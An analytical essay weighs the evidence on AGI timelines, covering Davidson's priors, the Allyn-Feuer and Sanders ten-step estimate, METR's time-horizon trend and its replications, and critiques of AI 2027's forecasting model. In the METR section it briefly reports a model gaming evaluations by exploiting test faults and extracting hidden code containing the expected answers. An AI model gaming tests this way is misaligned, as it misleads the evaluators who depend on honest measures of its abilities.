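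The result therefore depends mostly on the initial estimate of the annual chance of building AGI. To make that estimate, Davidson looked at several kinds of comparable achievement. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances that researchers had achieved, after a median of 75 years, but successes are easier to list than failures. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, though solving one is not much like building AGI. Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought the annual chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130. His best guess was 1 in 300, within a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He said that all the arguments were fairly weak and that people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

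A LessWrong commenter replying to *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's explanation, objected that nothing in AI research corresponds to a "first trial" and called the method useless. The objection is fair as a description of research, but a first-year chance of 1/300 can be understood more naturally as a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting work. Someone can have an opinion about that without believing that research is a series of yearly trials.

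Counting each year as one attempt treats 1960 and 2020 as equal amounts of effort, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work ever done by AI researchers as one attempt. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and the number of AI papers by more than 11%. If AI research keeps growing that fast, the coming years contain more attempts than they would in an ordinary field, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest model raises the estimate to about 15%, because computation was getting cheaper while developers were spending more on it. The largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million in the cautious version of that calculation and $100 billion in the aggressive one.

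Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimates were about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky concluded that specific evidence about AI does not face an enormous burden of proof, and Bayes' rule supports that conclusion, at least starting from Davidson's estimates. To move from Davidson's estimate for 2036 to Karnofsky's, the evidence must be about 1.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The corresponding ratios are about 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100.

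Davidson's method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI, which many people would consider the most important evidence. Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems at the time were far less capable than AGI. More capable models weaken that reason for lowering the figures, but how much they weaken it depends on how good the measured trends are as evidence.

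### Slow growth and past hype

Karnofsky also considered economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas he thought transformative AI might make it double every year or faster. If such a change were close, one might expect growth to be speeding up already. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

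He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. An Open Philanthropy model that extends this acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. In another report, Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and judged both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. But the model fits the industrial revolution badly, and economists disagree about whether the old data show steady acceleration at all. Richer people have also had fewer children, which could hold growth back unless machines replace workers. The long record makes it harder to dismiss explosive growth as unprecedented, but it is poor evidence for any particular date.

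The absence of an economic boom today counts against short timelines only if growth would pick up well before transformative AI arrives. If AI had little effect on total output until it could do most of a job without help, growth would look ordinary a few years beforehand whether or not the forecast was right, so ordinary growth today would barely count for or against it.

Other sceptics point out that enthusiasts have promised human-level AI before. Cold Takes draws on a historical review, also from Open Philanthropy, which found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, although people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After that, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointment. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs with narrow commercial uses. Karnofsky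 concluded that there have not been repeated waves of failed forecasts of transformative AI, so the history gives little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates.

He is right that one long period of excessive optimism is weak support for a general law, but it is still a case in which leading researchers expected success much too soon. The reviewer wasn't sure that he would have seen through the optimism at the time, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms would have persuaded him. The clearest lesson is about the evidence more than the prior. If researchers become confident both when human-level AI is near and when it is decades away, their confidence is weak evidence that it is near. This is less of a problem for an argument that doesn't rely on their confidence.

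Karnofsky complained more broadly that demands for proof are often too general, as when people reject any claim that sounds wild, makes someone's own cause hugely important, or lacks a robust expert consensus. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and if they reasoned this way, they would conclude that they didn't unless they had overwhelming evidence. He did not think they could count on having such evidence when they needed it.

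Sceptics can answer that a rule isn't bad just because it misleads a few people. If people in each of 1,000 centuries denied that theirs was the most important, 999 of the centuries would be right about themselves. The complaint is persuasive if the one mistake would do more harm than the rule prevents in all the other cases, but that is a reason to act at a lower probability, not to raise the prior. The complaint is also stronger against an evidence bar than against a low prior. Someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 can revise it as evidence accumulates, whereas someone who refuses to consider anything short of a consensus may learn nothing until the consensus forms.

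### Precedent and the product of many steps

Ted Sanders, a forecaster who has worked as a research engineer at OpenAI, thinks the burden of proof falls on people who expect the future to break with the past. In a forum comment about existential risk from AI, he noted that nobody has ever built AGI, and that no cheap and easily copied technology has ever killed more than a million people. Sceptics can point to this record, but people who predict a break with it need a model or principle that explains why the future will be different. Sanders suspected that this is why their case relies so much on theoretical arguments with many steps. If so, the narrative arguments that fergusq disliked may come from the subject rather than from carelessness.

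Precedent favours the sceptics, and the rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much. Davidson's figures of 2.6% and 5.6% already account for 70 years in which nobody built AGI, so someone who starts from them and then demands extra evidence because AGI would be unprecedented is counting the same fact twice.

Sanders also co-wrote a paper with a much lower estimate, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined the target as AI that is already doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They divided the path to it into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

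| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
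| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives 0.4%. The first five steps alone bring the estimate down to about 1%, and the definition of AGI affects it much more than the risk of war or regulation does. In his comments, Sanders gave AGI by 2043 a far higher chance than cheap, widely deployed AGI, and said he would also have given a higher figure for AI that more than doubled world output. Those earlier achievements are the relevant ones for many decisions, because a government might need to prepare for an expensive AGI long before robots can do a plumber's job for $25 an hour.

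Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, but estimating that way is hard. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI development goes well and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. In the other, it goes badly and each step has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because in the good world they tend to succeed together. Someone estimating correctly would start at 60%, raise the second step to 75% because the first success suggests a good world, and keep raising the later ones.

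They replied that they had made such adjustments, for instance by assuming that a world on course for cheap AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours. Some of the connections also make early arrival less likely, since AGI might provoke regulation or war. The objection therefore does not show that 0.4% is too low, but the figure does depend on ten difficult conditional judgements, and small biases in the same direction would compound.

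When readers pressed him, Sanders agreed that giving weight to certain scenarios the paper had left out would produce much higher numbers. He also agreed that the estimate for disruption from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might be too high because it assumed today's concentration of chip production. Another critic argued that if the first five steps succeed only shortly before 2043, little time remains for anything to derail them. Sanders answered that derailments are events that would stop those steps from happening. The critic noted, however, that the paper often justifies its derailment risks by assuming that AGI already exists.

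The least probable step, at 16%, depends heavily on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, while Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of about 10^15 for matching what the brain does. Raising this step's probability to 80% would increase the product of all the steps only to 2%. But if AGI needs less computing power, it also needs fewer chips and power stations, and raising the probability of that step to 90% as well gives about 4%. Changing one disputed estimate can therefore raise the result tenfold, though it would still be below the judges' range.

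Davidson's estimate for 2036 rose slightly when he treated AGI as several separate achievements. With a first-year chance of 1/300, it went from 4.2% for one achievement to 5.4% for two. He had kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research fixed, so adding a second achievement made success less likely in the early decades and more likely later. He assumed that the achievements were independent, which he called fairly unrealistic. Breaking a goal into steps does not by itself make it improbable, and the result depends on what the forecaster believes about the steps and how many remain.

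### From a century to a few years

A forecaster can give a high probability that AI will transform the world this century and a very low one that it will do so soon. Sanders gave 0.4% by 2043 but 41% by 2100, with a quick guess of 3% for 2053. Karnofsky gave two thirds by 2100 but only a little over 10% by 2036. Persuading a sceptic that AI will probably transform the world this century therefore doesn't by itself make a case for changing laws or careers this year.

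Claims about the next few years start from much lower priors. Given 70 years without success, Davidson's formula puts the probability of AGI within five years at about 1.3% if the first-year chance was 1/300, and 2.9% if it was 1/100. The forecast quoted from *Broad timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. Raising those priors to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 74 or 34, respectively. Automating AI research is a narrower goal than AGI, so its prior may be somewhat higher. A prior that counts attempts by computing power instead of years would also be higher. Several independent findings of moderate strength could together supply the remaining evidence needed. But findings that all reflect the same growth in computing power are not independent, and a prior based on computing power already includes that growth.

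## Whether the measured trends in AI capability have been replicated

The evidence people cite most often for short timelines is METR's finding that the software tasks AI models can complete have been getting longer at a steady exponential rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calling METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR's study is the one fergusq wanted other researchers to repeat with better methods.

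A direct replication repeats a study with the same method to see whether the result holds, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. How much either would add depends on what METR did and where it could have gone wrong.

### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer can score all the tasks.

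METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

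Each AI model tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The researchers fit h and β to each model's results separately. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. These are human working times, and the model usually finishes much faster.

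Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling every 207 days. To see how much the doubling time depended on the particular tasks they used, they recalculated it 10,000 times with randomly redrawn tasks and attempts. In 95% of the recalculations, it was between 166 and 240 days.

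Timelines depend more on the doubling time than on any single horizon. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they seem to be, which is less than two years of progress at the measured rate. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the measured doubling time.

### How precise the figures are

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models and compared the resulting doubling times with those from the original tasks. By then, the doubling time estimated from the original tasks had fallen from 207 days to 196 as newer models were added.

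| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not rerun the oldest models and both calculations use the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Where METR had new estimates for all or nearly all of the models, progress looked faster on the enlarged suite. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR attributed these changes mostly to the change of tasks and to chance.

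The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval is too wide to show whether the model's horizon was closer to three hours or to twelve.

Critics had already complained that too few tasks supported the recent part of the trend. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the horizons of the best models in 2025 rose through the range of one to four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that the error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly better. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* made a similar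 critique, and one of METR's researchers replied that they had made as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

The complaint about overlapping confidence intervals is partly mistaken. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every model's time horizon, and METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than it can measure either. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) still advised against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. A trend from seconds to hours can hold even if the measurements are off by a factor of two, but a claim that progress sped up last spring may not.

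METR (2026) also corrected its own mistake in March. The curve-fitting software penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The correction prompted a wider check of reasonable choices that could have been made differently. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result. The human timings are also noisy. Four in five attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's estimate of the task's true length, and the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded because extreme measurements tend to be exaggerated.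 Excluding the public tasks and adjusting for this noise lowers the horizon from about 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes. That reduction equals five to eight months of progress at doubling times between 131 and 207 days.

Cheating caused a much bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited faults in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these figures robust. Rerunning the tests would not have helped, because the result depends on what should count as completing a task.

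By then METR was warning on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research. Five well-chosen tasks may be a better test of this than 228 that are mostly too easy, but their results can't be used to extend the old trend line.

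### What a second study adds

Suppose a trend is certain to appear in a study if it is real, and has a one in three chance of appearing if it isn't real. A study that finds the trend then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and two independent studies that both find it have a combined ratio of 9.

Suppose the second study shares a flaw with the first and would repeat its false result nine times out of ten. The chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × 9/10, or 30%, and the combined ratio is only about 3.3. A starting probability of 8% would rise to 44% after the independent studies but only to 22% after the flawed pair. So a replication is most informative when it could have avoided the error people suspect in the original.

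When METR moved to Inspect, testing software developed by the UK AI Security Institute, it ran its original tasks with five models on both the old system and the new one. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, and all five new estimates were within the old intervals. A quirk of the old software is therefore unlikely to have produced the trend. But both tests used the same tasks and human timings, so any fault in those would affect both sets of results.

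*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data from outside the organisation. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from a guess. ErnestScribbler let these times vary and accounted for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. They rose by 28–47% when failed attempts were counted, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

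METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers, and this possible bias remained untested. Better programmers finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the measured growth would be too slow. METR was concerned about the opposite error, that task lengths were exaggerated. Settling the matter would require new timings, ideally with people assigned to tasks at random.

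Testing the trend on other tasks in the same field is a stronger check. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, using other people's time estimates. The horizon again grew exponentially, but the rate replicated less well, with a doubling time of about 70 days compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates were too low for easy problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

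METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the time horizons differed in length. They were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A statement that "AI has a time horizon of ten hours" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of models' cybersecurity abilities are a conceptual replication of METR's work. Insofar as the institute uses its own tasks and timings, errors in METR's cannot explain its results. However, METR also tests cybersecurity, and hacking tasks usually have a clear test of success, such as getting into a system. If models do much better when success is easy to check, both organisations would overestimate how well models do on tasks where success is harder to check.

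These checks mostly support the claim that models are completing much longer software tasks every year. They give much less support to the exact horizons, or to any particular date for a further speed-up. Setting the burden of proof so high that imprecise horizons disqualify the whole study would also exclude the trend toward longer tasks, which is its best-supported finding.

### The trial that developers began to avoid

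METR has also run a randomised trial, the design that advocates of evidence-based policy generally prefer. In 2025, it measured how quickly experienced open-source developers did their ordinary work when each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for easy tasks, and any difference in speed might have come from the tasks rather than the AI.

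The AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. At that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, so someone looking only at the benchmark would probably have expected it to save time. The two results are compatible. An expert who already knows the software may need only minutes for a task that would take a newcomer an hour, and may then lose more time instructing the AI and checking its work than it saves. Still, nobody could have learned of the slowdown from the benchmark, and the trial supports fergusq's insistence on rigorous studies.

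METR had trouble studying the AI tools of late 2025. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that developers were so afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI that they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

Developers can badly bias a trial of AI tools by withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no effect, however carefully the researchers randomise the others. Losing the developers who benefit most would have a similar effect. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because a more useful tool is harder to give up.

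The developers' reluctance to go without the tools is some evidence that the tools had become more useful, but it is weaker evidence than a measured change in speed. People can grow attached to a tool, or dislike going without it, even if it doesn't make them faster. Estimating the size of the benefit would require other data or a trial that people are willing to finish.

Anyone who counted only randomised trials, and so relied on the completed 2025 trial alone, would be judging AI in late 2026 by tools more than a year and a half old. Trials are still worth running, and researchers might keep more people in them by paying participants more or by forbidding AI for shorter periods. But even though randomised trials are the strongest design, each one tests only particular tools with particular people, and its results go out of date quickly because the tools change every few months. An older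 trial and a newer study with a weaker design can each correct for what the other misses.

### From software tasks to other work

Even perfect replication would not answer fergusq's complaint about evidence mismatch. Suppose everyone agreed that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. If such a trend had a 90% chance of appearing when AGI is less than ten years away and a 45% chance when it is not, its likelihood ratio would be 2. More studies of the same trend could not raise that ratio, but evidence that the progress extends to other kinds of work could.

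Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources or conditions that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that messiness delays progress rather than stopping it. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, so they were still tidier than much of what people do at work.

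Automatic scoring misses some failures, because a program can pass every test and still be too badly written to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI contributions that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code or broken conventions. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

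Developers can also train models by rewarding correct answers on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training is easiest, and warned that progress on tasks with less obvious right answers may not have sped up in the same way.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These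 tasks are closer to the part of research where people decide what is worth doing, so someone who expects AI to automate research soon has to explain how models will learn to do them.

Some AI companies now publish figures from their own research. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but 25% at writing code for running them. OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise. OpenAI researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas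 behind the company's latest models.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from company data. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

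Part of this gap comes from differences in whose working time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers. METR's horizons are close to contractor time, while a company's researchers presumably judge a task by how long it would take someone who knows the work. Dividing Naam's gaps by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of about 2 to 8 unexplained. This estimate is rough because it applies a finding from a few of METR's tasks to two other companies, but it suggests that the benchmark is overoptimistic by much less than a factor of 40 when both sides measure time the same way.

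The slow growth that Naam found also depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. METR's curve can roughly convert OpenAI's percentages into horizons if the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The 50% horizon then rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in the latest figures, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, and 80% success is well outside the range of the figures. Still, agents could plausibly have become much better at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones.

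Which of the two horizons matters depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful for finding a faster algorithm, because a researcher can test each attempt and throw away the failures. It is much less useful when checking the work takes as long as doing it, or when a single mistake could do serious harm. Forecasts that AI will soon automate all of AI research depend on progress in both kinds of task, and the evidence of progress is considerably better for tasks whose results are quick to check.

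The most direct evidence would come from measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR studied this inside Anthropic. According to Naam, it estimated that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

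Outsiders have little means of deciding between them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ErnestScribbler could download the time-horizon study's data, change an assumption and see how that affected the trend. Nobody outside can do that with the redacted evidence, so fergusq's demand for scrutiny is stronger here than against the published trend.

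## How much weight forecasting models and expert forecasts deserve

METR measures existing models, so getting from its measurements to a date for AGI requires a forecast. Although a forecast of a one-time event can't be replicated, anyone can change a forecasting model's assumptions to see how far the date moves, or compare the model's output with data that its makers didn't use. Forecasters who have been making predictions for several years also have a track record to check.

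AI 2027, which fergusq criticised as a narrative argument, is a good case to test because its authors published their code and have graded their own predictions. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and describes, month by month, how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. By the time it came out, none of its authors had 2027 as their median date, the date by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening. Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it is fairer to test the forecast behind it.

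### From time horizons to a date

The timeline model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will exist. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend, starting in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland chose ten years of human work as the horizon at which an AI would be a superhuman coder, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model calculates when the horizon will get that long, adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, and then shortens the total because better AI should speed up AI research.

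The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n is, the result never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. With about 2,000 working hours in a year, and before any allowance for faster research, the two thresholds give these waiting times:

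| | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Wait with a constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it adds only eight months to the forecast. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

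*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist called titotal, objected that AI 2027's forecasters had barely justified this curve. Their main argument was that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might require fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job needs experience. Another of their arguments, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, implied slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it. titotal also reported that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

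The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. Its equation for research speed implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past. That may be fair about some of the graphs, but the same equation produces the future speed-up, and removing that speed-up made Lifland's median four years later in the original version of the model.

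A better fit would not have solved the problem, because METR had only 11 data points at the time and titotal found two curves that matched them about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, though he endorsed none of them. Each had a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

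The authors preferred their second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. It forecasts when AI will match the best human score, extends the time horizon from there, and adds time for the remaining gaps between doing well on tests and doing the job. titotal discovered that the code never used the curve the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. Lifland said the curve had informed those judgements, but Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's entire 80% range. The gaps are guesses too, and *Comments on AI 2027* argues that lists of remaining gaps have a poor track record because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones.

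Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, thanked titotal and paid him $500. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model. They also defended using judgement where no data exist, and maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their timeline model was the best available. The best available model can still be a poor one if the others are worse. Lifland first replied that the criticism would not move his median much, then said that it might, and in July 2025 he moved his date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Outsiders could find those errors because the code was public.

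The group has since changed its method. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) concedes that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, since nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job. The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1, and the simplest version of the new model assumes that this gain grows exponentially.

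Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 times would correspond to an "automated coder". A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Requiring a speed-up of 32 times adds less than four months. Changing the present speed-up makes more difference. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times, which shortens the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, lengthens it to 44. The new model is less sensitive to the definition of the goal than the old one, but it depends on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure because the best sources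 are staff surveys and a trial that many developers avoided.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would be, because he estimated the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

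### Predictions against events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In August 2026 the group revised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. It thought the scenario had been very accurate about coding in early 2026 but wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

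The percentages depend a good deal on the grading method. Averaging the individual predictions for 2025, instead of grouping them by category first, would have raised 65% to 75%. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the shorter list. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the mistaken graph. Someone judging the forecast by the graph would therefore think it had failed on this measure, even though growth was in line with the underlying model.

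Even a perfect score on the 2025 questions would be limited evidence for the scenario's predictions for 2027, when AIs doing AI research make progress explosive. One of titotal's six curves follows the recent trend for a year or two and then flattens, and a forecaster who believed in that curve would also have done well on the 2025 questions.

In 2021 Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) claims that he got nearly everything right. Two of the errors it mentions are that American restrictions on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The record is impressive, but the account comes from a co-author of AI 2027, and people naturally remember the forecaster who was right among the many who tried.

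The forecast dates have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
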